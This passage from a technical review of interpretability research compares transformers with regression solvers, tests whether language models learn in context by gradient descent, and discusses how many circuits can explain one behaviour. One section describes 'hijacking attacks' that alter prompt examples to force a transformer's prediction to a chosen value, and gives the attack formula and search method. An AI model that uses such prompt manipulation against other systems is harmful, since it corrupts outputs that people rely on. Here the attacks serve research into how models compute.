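Researchers can also test the candidate solvers by changing the prompt, which, unlike overwriting activations, requires neither access to the network's internals nor a guess about what they hold. Solvers that give the same answers on prompts like those in training may give different answers on prompts unlike them, so researchers can look for such prompts and see which solver's answer the network matches. Fu and colleagues used ill-conditioned data in this way, and their results were evidence against the hypothesis that each layer performs a few gradient steps.

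No prompt can distinguish Newton's iteration from the gradient descent that matches it, because the two give the same results on all data. Most other pairs of solvers are easier to distinguish.

### Forcing a chosen answer

In the earlier two-eigenvalue example, the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), the labels are 1 and 0.5, and the step size is 1. The correct prediction for the query (1, 1) is 2. Suppose an adversary may change only the second example and wants the prediction to be 5.

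| Second example | One gradient step | Four gradient steps, or two Newton iterations | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.25 | 1.68 | 2 |
| Label changed to 8 | 5 | 11.94 | 17 |
| Input changed to (0, 0.125) | 1.06 | 1.24 | 5 |
| Input changed to (0, 8) | 5 | −984,559 | 1.06 |

A new label does not change the data matrix, so every solver keeps its spectral filter and the existing differences between solvers grow. A new input changes an eigenvalue, which becomes 0.016 for the small input, where four gradient steps recover only 6% of the coefficient. For the large input it becomes 64, which is far too large for a step size of 1, so the iteration diverges. In each case, an attack that works perfectly on one solver has a large error on another.

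Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, used such "hijacking attacks" to compare transformers with solvers. For a one-layer linear transformer, they could calculate the attack exactly. The prediction is $x^\top B X^\top y$, where $B$ is the learned preconditioner, so replacing the first example with $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$ forces the answer $y_{\text{bad}}$ if

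$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{i \ge 2} y_i\, x^\top B x_i}{x^\top B x_{\text{adv}}}.$$

A similar formula gives an input that has the same effect while the label stays fixed. Both attacks provably work at every point in training, given a particular initialization.

No such formula exists for a standard transformer, so they searched for attacks by gradient descent. They set a few randomly chosen examples to zero, then adjusted them over 100 steps to bring the network's output closer to a target. The target was a blend of the right answer and the answer for an unrelated weight vector, with a parameter $\alpha$ running from 0 (the right answer) to 1 (the unrelated one). The networks used the GPT-2 design with 2 to 16 layers, and the prompts had 40 examples with 20 features each.

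In an 8-layer network, changing one input was enough to bring the output very close to the target, but attacks on labels generally had to change several. This difference doesn't rule out any of the candidate solvers, even least squares, whose prediction is linear in the labels and can therefore be moved to any value by changing one. When Anwar and colleagues ran a similar search on least squares itself, single-label attacks also did much worse than single-input attacks, probably because of the search. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, changing one label by 1 typically moves the least-squares prediction by about 0.16. At the learning rate they used for least squares, 0.01, their 1,000 steps would leave roughly 60% of the gap to the target.

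### Which attacks transfer

If two networks run the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should also steer the other's predictions to the target. The clearest result concerns a single gradient step. Attacks from the formulas hit their targets almost exactly on linear transformers that Anwar and colleagues had trained in the ordinary way. On GPT-2 networks of every depth, the same attacks made the predictions worse but did not bring them to the target. This rules out that the GPT-2 networks run one gradient step of the kind that a linear transformer learns, but they could still run many steps, which can respond very differently (see the table above).

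For least squares, the results depend on the direction of transfer. Anwar and colleagues attacked either the transformer or least squares and measured the gap between the two methods' predictions on the altered prompts. The gap grew with $\alpha$ in both directions. When they changed three inputs per prompt, attacks designed for least squares left some transformers close to the least-squares prediction, while attacks designed for transformers produced a much larger gap. When they changed seven labels instead, this asymmetry disappeared except in the 12- and 16-layer networks. The 16-layer network behaved anomalously throughout, and the 2- and 12-layer networks sometimes did.

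Anwar and colleagues conclude that transformers probably have weaknesses that least squares lacks. That seems right, and it rules out exact least squares as a description of what these networks do on all prompts. But they compared the transformers only with least squares and a single gradient step, and an iterative solver with a limited number of steps might produce the same asymmetry. An attack can make such a solver fail by using inputs too large for its step size, which do not harm least squares. Changing the labels cannot cause this failure, because the eigenvalues stay the same. Running the same attacks on Newton's iteration, GD++ and gradient descent with many steps would test this explanation, but it would not explain the 12- and 16-layer exceptions.

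Anwar and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between transformers that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. Attacks transferred quite well between networks with 3 or 6 layers, but progressively worse as the networks got deeper. Attacks on the deeper networks also transferred poorly to networks of other depths. They suggest that larger networks may learn different algorithms from the same training procedure.

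They also acknowledge that the test can't distinguish different algorithms from different versions of one algorithm. This is a serious limitation, because an attack search finds whatever changes the source network's output. If two networks both approximate least squares but make different small errors on unusual inputs, the search will exploit the source network's errors, and the attack will fail on the other network. A useful control would be a pair of networks built to run the same known solver, with slightly different errors added to each.

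Training on attacked prompts gives better evidence that networks with similar accuracy can run different algorithms. Anwar and colleagues trained networks for 500,000 ordinary steps, then for another 100,000 on attacked prompts. The networks became much harder to hijack, even with attacks that changed seven examples, though the attacks used in training had changed only three. Accuracy on normal prompts fell moderately after training against label attacks and hardly at all after training against input attacks.

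Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent and Newton's iteration all predict with a weighted sum of the labels, where the weights depend only on the inputs. Changing one label by a large enough amount can therefore move the prediction to any value, unless that label's weight is zero. A network that really resists label attacks cannot be running any of these solvers on the attacked prompts. The 100-step search for attacks may have missed stronger ones, but the same search succeeded before the extra training, so the training changed the networks' behavior.

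### More iterations at the same training loss

Networks can differ in this way even when their training loss is exactly zero. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, prove this for a linear transformer that applies one layer $k$ times, each time writing down a new estimate of the regression weights. They assume infinitely many examples and inputs with the same variance $\gamma$ in every direction. If the true weight in some direction is $c$, the estimate $u_t$ changes according to

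$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\gamma\,(c - \omega u_t), \qquad u_0 = 0,$$

where the network learns $\eta$ and $\omega$. With $\omega = 1$, this is gradient descent. With any other value, the estimate heads for $c/\omega$ instead of the right answer.

Suppose that the training data have variance 1 in half of the prompts and 3 in the other half, and that the network gets two iterations. The best settings have $\eta\omega = 1/2$, so each iteration multiplies the distance to $c/\omega$ by 1/2 at variance 1 and by −1/2 at variance 3. After two iterations, the estimate has covered 3/4 of the distance at both variances. The best settings also have $\omega = 3/4$, so the iterations converge to $4c/3$, and three quarters of that is $c$. The training loss is therefore zero, although further iterations would move the estimate away from $c$ and toward $4c/3$.

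At variance 2, the first iteration goes all the way to $4c/3$ and the estimate stays there. If the true weight is 3, the network outputs 4. More iterations make this error smaller:

| Iterations | $\omega$ | Training loss | Output at variance 2 (true weight 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0 | 3.05 |

For training variances $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ with mean $m$ and half-difference $h$, Xue and colleagues show that the expected squared error over $d$ features at a new variance $\gamma$ is

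$$d\left(\frac{(m-\gamma)^k - h^k}{m^k - h^k}\right)^2.$$

For even $k$ and any new variance between 0 and $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$, this falls steadily as $k$ grows. The squared distance between the learned weights and the nearest weights that implement gradient descent also falls, as $d(h/m)^{2k}$.

The training loss does not determine the algorithm because it constrains the spectral filter only at the eigenvalues that occur in training. All three networks in the table, like least squares, have a filter of exactly 1 at eigenvalues 1 and 3, but they differ everywhere else. Gradient descent itself would do worse in training. With $\omega = 1$ and $\eta = 1/2$, two steps miss a quarter of the answer at both training variances, so minimizing the loss favors the imitation.

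The theorem describes the settings that minimize the loss, not the outcome of a training run, and it restricts the form of the weight matrices. Within those restrictions, the best settings for a given number of iterations $k$ are unique, so the loss and $k$ together determine the network. A researcher who knew only the loss could not tell two iterations from six.

Xue and colleagues also trained networks that apply one standard transformer layer repeatedly on a different task, jumping back four times through a sequence of symbols to find the right one. Accuracy was close to 100% after about 2 repetitions on sequences like those in training, but it kept improving up to about 44 repetitions on sequences from outside the training distribution. So the effect is not limited to the idealized setting, although this experiment does not show which algorithm the networks learned.

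### Gradient descent in pretrained language models

Researchers trained all of these networks on examples of the same task they tested them on. Language models instead learn from ordinary text, and their ability to use examples in a prompt is a by-product. In 2023, Dai and colleagues claimed that language models also learn in context by gradient descent, in a much stronger sense. They argued that examples in the prompt change the model's computation in much the same way as fine-tuning on those examples, which updates the model's own weights by gradient descent.

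The theoretical argument applies the earlier match between a gradient step and linear attention in reverse. A gradient step on a linear layer adds $\sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$ to the layer's output for a new input $x$, where $e_i$ is the error on example $i$ times the step size. Linear attention computes sums of this form, so it can be described as a gradient step. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) restates both this equivalence and a version for softmax attention, in which the gradient step applies to transformed inputs.

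The algebra works for any attention weights, including random ones. We can use it to describe whatever an attention layer sends as an "error", but this doesn't show that the layer has compared a prediction with a label. The claim about real language models therefore depends on measurements.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated those measurements with the same kind of 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-like model. The main measure is the cosine similarity between two changes in a layer's attention output, one from adding examples to the prompt and one from fine-tuning on them.

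Dai and colleagues rescaled each output to length 1 before calculating the changes, which inflates the score. For example, separately adding two unrelated random vectors to an output $z$, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$, produces two unrelated changes. After rescaling, however, both changes include a component along $-z$, and their cosine similarity is 1/4. Without the rescaling, the average score for real fine-tuning across six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

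Deutch and colleagues then ran the same test on untrained models. These models can't learn in context, yet they scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. On SST2, a set of movie-review sentences, the untrained model scored 0.09 and the trained one 0.05. A second measure, based on changes in attention scores, supported the original claim more. On SST5, a similar dataset with five sentiment labels, the trained model scored 0.31 and the untrained one 0.05, although the two were nearly tied on two other datasets. These results are very strong evidence against the first measure, but the second still shows some resemblance that needs explaining.

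In fine-tuning, the gradient for an early layer depends on the layers after it, but in-context learning happens in a forward pass, where later layers cannot influence earlier ones. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning that updates each layer using only a prediction read from that layer. The average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 on the first measure and from 0.267 to 0.336 on the second. These scores are still low, and the researchers caution that the improvement may have other causes, such as the variant's larger gradients.

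Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that a language model cannot be running ordinary gradient descent on the whole set of examples in its prompt. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order cannot matter, but language models are known to give different answers when the examples are reordered. This argument applies to updates of the full model and of a smaller model inside it.

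Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent on one example at a time depends on order, and that Dai and colleagues had used it that way. This answers the logical argument, but Shen and colleagues had also measured the size of the effect. They gave LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably more across these orders than they did after fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, both of which are order-sensitive. This is evidence against the versions they ran, but not against every possible sequential update.

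They also compared the outputs directly, using four datasets and up to eight examples. The ten most probable next words overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave an accuracy of 0.42, and it needed 512 examples to reach 0.69, roughly what in-context learning achieved with far fewer. One likely reason is that the model can already classify news and uses the examples mainly to recognize the task.

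Shen and colleagues make a weaker argument based on the weights. In the hand-built gradient-descent construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would be zero at LLaMA's size, and LLaMA's actual matrices are far less sparse. However, rotating the coordinates in which the network stores its activations would fill in the zeros without changing what a linear transformer computes. Dense weights therefore rule out the construction as published, but not a rotated version of it.

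These tests make it unlikely that language models imitate fine-tuning of their own weights. They provide much less evidence about gradient descent on a small hidden model, the kind that von Oswald and colleagues found in linear transformers. Shen and colleagues tried fine-tuning only one matrix in a middle or deep layer, which did not match in-context learning either, but they could not search every subset of weights. The models' behavior also does not identify a single alternative. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and nearest-neighbor classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar examples.

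A more direct test would give a language model the regression problem itself. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) describe such a test of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*. They planned to compare the model's average error with that of one gradient step and of GD++, and then to replace the straight lines with sine waves. The paper gives no results for TinyLlama, so the test does not rule out any of the candidate solvers.

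### When failure elsewhere counts against an algorithm

Transformers trained on regression often fail on prompts unlike those they were trained on. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a "cliff-shaped collapse" in networks that had performed well on familiar data, and contrasts this with kernel ridge regression and other standard methods. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar failures in transformers trained on least squares. It also describes a correlation between the networks' behavior and the spectrum of the training data, which it presents as a sign of memorization.

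A defender of the solver account can reply that a network may run an algorithm on familiar prompts but not on others. A pocket calculator does multiply, even though it shows an error when the result has too many digits.

The reply is even stronger for iterative solvers, because some of them fail even when they run exactly as specified. Gradient descent tuned for inputs of variance 1 fails at larger variances, as in the earlier four-step example. With 12 steps the change is abrupt: the error is 28% of the answer at variance 1.9 and about three times the answer at variance 2.1. Such an abrupt failure is evidence against exact least squares, but it is exactly what we should expect from gradient descent with a fixed step size.

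Similarly, a correlation with the training spectrum need not mean memorization. Zhao points out that a preconditioner suited to the usual covariance of the training inputs can speed up gradient descent on typical prompts. The weights of a network with such a preconditioner would reflect the spectrum of its training data, and the network might do badly on other data even though it still runs gradient descent.

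In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems whose true weights lay in a restricted subspace, then tested it on subspaces at other angles. When the training weights came from a single Gaussian distribution, the error depended on the angle and the layer failed to generalize. When they came from a union of several subspaces, it generalized to every angle, including ones that never occurred in training. Such a layer can do little more than one preconditioned gradient step in either case, so failure on new data reflected which preconditioner it had learned, not whether it was using gradient descent.

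But if we treat every failure as falling outside the algorithm's range, no unusual prompt can count against the algorithm. The same reply could defend any candidate that fits the familiar prompts, including one that interpolates between answers memorized in a large table.

The defender therefore needs to say in advance where the algorithm should fail and what errors it should make there. The one-layer network of von Oswald and colleagues passes this test, since its error on larger inputs grew as gradient descent's did. Nobody has shown that a particular iterative solver would fail on the same prompts as the GPT-2 networks that Anwar and colleagues attacked, and give the same wrong answers. Until someone does, "least squares on familiar prompts" describes what these networks predict but not how they compute it. Interventions such as the earlier label flip can test the computation on familiar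 prompts, because reversing every label in a regression prompt produces another ordinary prompt.

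## All explanations of small logic networks, counted

The regression studies compared transformers with only a handful of candidate solvers. In a very small network, researchers can test every possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks trained to compute logic functions and found that enormous numbers of explanations passed the usual tests perfectly.

Their main example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With 0 for false and 1 for true, there are only four possible input pairs, so researchers can check an explanation on all of them. If several explanations pass, testing more inputs can't rule any of them out, as testing more prompts might for the regression networks.

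### Four searches

Méloux and colleagues used both strategies from the opening section, which they call "where-then-what" (circuit first) and "what-then-where" (algorithm first). Each involves two searches:

- Circuits: They went through the parts of the network and kept every one that gives the right answer on all four inputs without the rest.
- Interpretations: For each of these perfect circuits, they looked for every consistent way to read the neurons as logic gates. An interpretation specifies which activations of a neuron count as "true" and which gate the neuron computes.
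- Algorithms: For the second strategy, they listed formulas that compute XOR through intermediate steps.
- Mappings: They paired the intermediate variables of each formula with groups of neurons, ran interchange interventions, and kept the pairings with an IIA of 100%. They counted only minimal mappings, which contain no superfluous neurons.

One small network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation. The second strategy, tried with only two candidate algorithms, gave 159 perfect minimal mappings.

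### Two formulas for the same neurons

Méloux and colleagues also describe a second XOR network, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. They tested 56 formulas on it, and four fit. Two of these were

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\bigl((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\bigr),$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\vee$ means "or". The first formula says that the inputs are not both true and at least one of them is. The second says that it is not the case that both are true or neither is.

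Both formulas map to the same neurons. Suppose one neuron is high only when both inputs are true, and another is high when at least one input is true.

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | low | low | false |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | low | high | true |
| (1, 1) | high | high | false |

In the first formula, "low" counts as true for the first neuron and "high" for the second. The neurons then compute "not both" and "at least one", and the network combines them with "and". Swapping both labels gives the second formula, in which the neurons compute "both" and "neither", and the output is true when both of these are false.

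No interchange intervention can distinguish the two formulas. If we run the network on (1, 1) but copy in the first neuron's value from (0, 0), the first neuron is low and the second is high. Both formulas then predict "true". They also agree after every other swap, because each is a translation of the other, like programs A and B in the opening section.

The two formulas differ only in which level of activation is called "true", but Méloux and colleagues count them as different explanations, and a person reading them would probably do the same. Such relabeling can inflate the totals quickly. Two neurons with two possible labelings each allow four versions of the formula, and nine neurons allow 512, close to the average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. The number of substantially different explanations is therefore smaller than the raw counts.

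Some alternatives differ by more than their labels, however. XOR can also be written as "A and not B, or B and not A". The first step of this formula separates the input (1, 0) from the other three, which neither neuron in the table does under any labeling. The test also excludes most candidates, since 52 of the 56 formulas did not fit the second network.

### A network that uses both methods

Some networks have several perfect circuits because they really do the same job more than once. As an invented example, take a network with four hidden neurons, each of which outputs 0 or 1:

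$$h_1 = A \wedge B, \quad h_2 = A \vee B, \quad h_3 = A \wedge \neg B, \quad h_4 = B \wedge \neg A.$$

The network outputs "true" if $\tfrac12(h_2 - h_1 + h_3 + h_4)$ is greater than 0.25. The sum is 1 when exactly one input is true and 0 otherwise, so the network computes XOR.

The first two neurons can do this without the others, since $\tfrac12(h_2 - h_1)$ is 0.5 when exactly one input is true and 0 otherwise. The last two can also do it alone, using a different formula. Of the 15 ways to choose at least one neuron, six give a perfect circuit: these two pairs, three of the four groups of three, and the whole network.

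The intact network adds the contributions of both pairs on every input, so picking one as the mechanism would be wrong. But removing either pair leaves every answer correct, so a researcher who tested whether each pair was necessary would conclude that neither was.

### More explanations in wider networks

The number of explanations rises steeply with the width of the network. Between the narrowest and widest networks that Méloux and colleagues tested, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the count, probably because each neuron then has to contribute to more than one output.

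They also looked at a larger network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They could not feasibly search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in one part alone.

### Objections and replies

It is not obvious what these toy networks imply about a language model with billions of weights. A language model is far wider, which should increase the number of explanations, but it also performs many more tasks, which should reduce it. The experiments show both effects but not which is stronger at scale. Finding out requires direct tests on language models, which several researchers ran in 2026.

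Another objection is that the criteria are too loose. A circuit only has to give the right final answers, the weakest of the four claims in the opening section. This objection holds for the 85 circuits but not for the 159 mappings, which all scored perfectly on an intervention test. These mappings also pair variables only with whole groups of neurons, so allowing nonlinear alignment maps could only add more mappings. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria at once.

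Stricter criteria help, but they can exclude the wrong explanations. Many researchers require that the rest of the network fail at the task once the circuit is removed. In the four-neuron example, this requirement reduces the six perfect circuits to four. It excludes the two pairs, which are the smallest circuits and the easiest to understand, because when either pair is removed, the other can still do the task.

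Choosing the simplest explanation often still leaves more than one. Méloux and colleagues discuss simplicity as a tie-breaker, and it does rule out some explanations, such as circuits with neurons that make no difference. But the two pairs in the four-neuron network are the same size, and which of the two XOR formulas above is simpler depends on the notation. If "not" counts as an operation, the first formula uses four operations and the second uses five. If "not both" and "neither" count as single gates, each formula uses three.

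Even where one explanation is clearly the simplest, the network may not be using it, since ordinary training does not reward simplicity.

Méloux and colleagues also describe a pragmatic view, in which having several explanations is not a problem. If an explanation is meant to predict what a network will do or to change its behavior, any explanation that succeeds at this is good enough. This seems right as long as the alternatives agree about whatever the researcher wants to predict or change. For example, a researcher who needs only a regression network's predictions can describe it as $k$ Newton iterations or as $2^k$ gradient steps. But the two descriptions may predict different results when the network's stored labels are overwritten, so a researcher who plans to do that can't treat them as interchangeable. The studies of language models disagree about whether alternative explanations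 are interchangeable for a given purpose.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for different circuits that do the same job. Their main task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model is GPT-2 small, whose computational graph has about 32,500 edges, or connections between components. The researchers required each circuit to work by itself, with every other edge set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

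This produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both output the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. On eight other tasks, the overlap was 5% to 11%. In 20 searches on IOI, the circuits averaged about 930 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20.

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation and prove a version of it under assumptions that include local linearity. If the model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from individual edges, a circuit's output is the sum over the edges it keeps. There are so many possible circuits that many very different ones must have nearly the same sum. Small differences between the sums do not change the answer, as long as the right name is ahead by a clear margin. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that many subsets of edges produce the right output.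 A subset could do so by numerical coincidence, without corresponding to any procedure a person could describe.

The searches appear to converge on a common core, although Chen and colleagues conclude that they do not. In their results, all 20 circuits share 11 edges, whereas 20 random circuits of this size would be expected to share practically none. More importantly, those 11 edges alone achieve over 90% accuracy. Low overlap therefore doesn't mean that the circuits work independently, because a few shared edges may account for most of the accuracy while hundreds of others vary.

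From these 11 edges, Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three, which form a single path through the network and reach 86.7% accuracy. They argue that even these three are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two lowers it to about 31%, and the search found no circuit above 80% when the researchers banned all three. It found good circuits without the three edges only after the researchers split the task into its two possible orders of names. As a group, the three edges therefore seem very important for the task as a whole.

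Simplicity alone does not determine how much accuracy to give up when choosing among these circuits. The three-edge circuit is by far the simplest, but it gets about one answer in eight wrong, and none of its edges is individually necessary to the full model. The larger circuits are more accurate but much harder to understand.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

It is possible to test every subset of a small group of neurons, even though testing every circuit in a language model is impossible. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran such a test after a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but it answered "Simba" when Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a change needs, and whether different neurons could produce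 it.

The experiments use three smaller models and questions that need two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which asks who the main character is. This made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", and a similar change occurred in 28 of 32 cases across the three models. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

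Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer. In 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B, subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives may have more to do with the model's confidence than with separate mechanisms. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a fairly small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. When the lead is small, any of many small changes will switch the model's answer. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after looking at some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

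A second experiment is relevant to whether the criteria are too loose. In a smaller model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The effect was similar for rephrased and new questions. These neurons look important by the usual standards, but replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions did almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on these neurons being active, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city.

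This matters for the circuits of Chen and colleagues, who set all the other edges to zero. Doing so removes both the steady background signals that the rest of the network relies on and any information about the names. A circuit that works in this unusual state may have to replace the missing background signals, and there are probably many ways to do that.

### Different circuits, same computation?

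In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that most differences between circuits are superficial. They used a copying task in which the model sees five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and should predict the target. They made versions with common and rare words, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

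Searches using common and rare words found different circuits, but so did repeated searches using words of the same frequency. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three repeats. Even so, a circuit from one repeat was about as accurate on another repeat's data as on its own. Edges found for only one range of word frequencies improved accuracy on words from the other ranges by 81% to 97% as much as on words from their own.

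The circuits for the five versions of the task also shared a core of edges. The edges common to all five were not enough for good performance, especially in the larger models. But in models above 70 million parameters, including the edges found in at least three versions removed at least 99% of the shortfall. The core contained most of the attention heads that researchers already associated with copying, which is good evidence of a common mechanism.

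To check that their method could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorized answer. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to use. In six networks, they confirmed that the two rules depended on different components, then found that the extra edges from one rule's circuits gave no benefit on the other rule.

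Some of their other evidence is weaker. They swapped activations between prompts with common and rare words, and in the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time. But these swaps replaced everything at the final position, in a layer near the end of the network. The network may already have computed the answer by that layer, in which case the swap would succeed however the network had computed it.

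The strongest challenge comes from *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which examines how circuits depend on the researcher's choices. Mahale re-examined IOI in GPT-2 small, varying the search method, the way of removing edges, the measure of success and several other settings, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two of these circuits was 4%.

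Mahale then used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers are mainly responsible for the behavior and how spread out the circuit is. A company might file this kind of statement under the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior to early layers, and the second most common to late layers.

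This is a hard case for the pragmatic view, because the regulator receives the explanation itself, and two competent analysts could file contradictory ones. But much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching sizes.

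Bayat Makou and colleagues might reply that all these circuits compute the same thing. Mahale tested this by checking whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same examples. They agreed 60% of the time, but two circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

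The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Mahale's circuits scored 0.015, so knowing where one circuit fails is almost no help in predicting where another will. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The same correction matters for Bayat Makou and colleagues, who report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. Their circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96% across models. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of examples if both were 88% accurate, and about 92% if both were 96% accurate. The reported agreement is therefore about what chance would produce, and doesn't show that the circuits fail on the same examples.

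The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because circuits can be interchangeable in the sense that each gets most answers right and still fail on different examples. These different failures also don't show that the full network contains several mechanisms. Each circuit is the network with parts removed, and two versions of one mechanism with different parts missing could easily make different mistakes.

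Mahale's result also includes many circuits that hardly work. A third of them had only 10 edges, and accuracy among the smallest was about 51%, no better than guessing between the two names. Such circuits are weak evidence about whether good explanations are interchangeable. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%, so the bad circuits don't fully account for the low kappa.

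### What produces the variation

Some of the variation comes from the search and has little to do with the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit as an estimate that depends on the whole analysis, including the sample of inputs and the rule for selecting edges. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show that a better estimate can reduce this variation. Their method scores each edge by tracking how its activation changes as the input moves gradually from one prompt to another. When they repeated the search on new samples of the same kind of prompt, the circuits were at least as stable as those from a standard method, and often more stable.

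The differences between phrasings remained under a better method. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a grammar task in several sentence templates and found a circuit for each prompt. The circuits fell into two groups by template, and they overlapped a lot within each group but hardly at all between groups. The researchers conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings of one task, and that changing a circuit found with some phrasings may not reliably control the model on others.

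By the standard of Bayat Makou and colleagues, low overlap does not establish this unless the circuits from one group of templates also fail on the other. Still, the two findings are compatible, because replacing common words with rare ones does not change sentence structure, while a new template may change which positions the model has to compare. The IOI results also suggest this, since Chen and colleagues could avoid the three important edges only by treating the two orders of names as separate tasks.

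Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. The search may be unstable, several subsets of edges may each be adequate, or the intact network may have several independent routes to the answer, like the four-neuron example. They have direct evidence for the first two but not the third. They say that testing for independent routes would require disabling several circuits in a targeted way. In the four-neuron network, removing either pair alone changes nothing, but removing both makes the network answer "false" to everything.

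## Aligning any network to any algorithm with unrestricted maps

In the XOR networks, many mappings passed every interchange intervention even though each variable had to correspond to whole neurons. The definition of causal abstraction is much less restrictive, because it allows researchers to first transform the activations with any invertible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that if this function is unrestricted and a few fairly mild conditions hold, a network matches every algorithm that computes the same outputs. They also trained flexible alignment maps that matched an algorithm to language models that cannot do the task.

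### What a match requires

In this theory, an algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of these variables, and a second map $\omega$ pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ under consideration,

$$\tau\bigl(\text{network after } i\bigr) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i).$$

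Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the matching intervention on the algorithm. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) calls this kind of consistency "the fundamental rule of abstraction".

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the rule alone does not specify where the network holds each variable. A constructive abstraction specifies this by assigning each variable a separate group of neurons, with some neurons left over. But this is too strict for networks like the earlier two-neuron example, which holds p and q in rotated form. A distributed abstraction therefore applies an alignment map $\phi$ to each layer and divides the resulting coordinates instead of the neurons.

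Suppose that $\phi$ turns an activation vector into two parts, $z_V$ for the variable $V$ and $z_{\text{rest}}$ for everything else. To give $V$ the value it has on a source input, we combine parts from the two runs and translate back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\bigl(z_V^{\text{source}},\, z_{\text{rest}}^{\text{base}}\bigr).$$

The network then continues from $h_{\text{new}}$ as usual.

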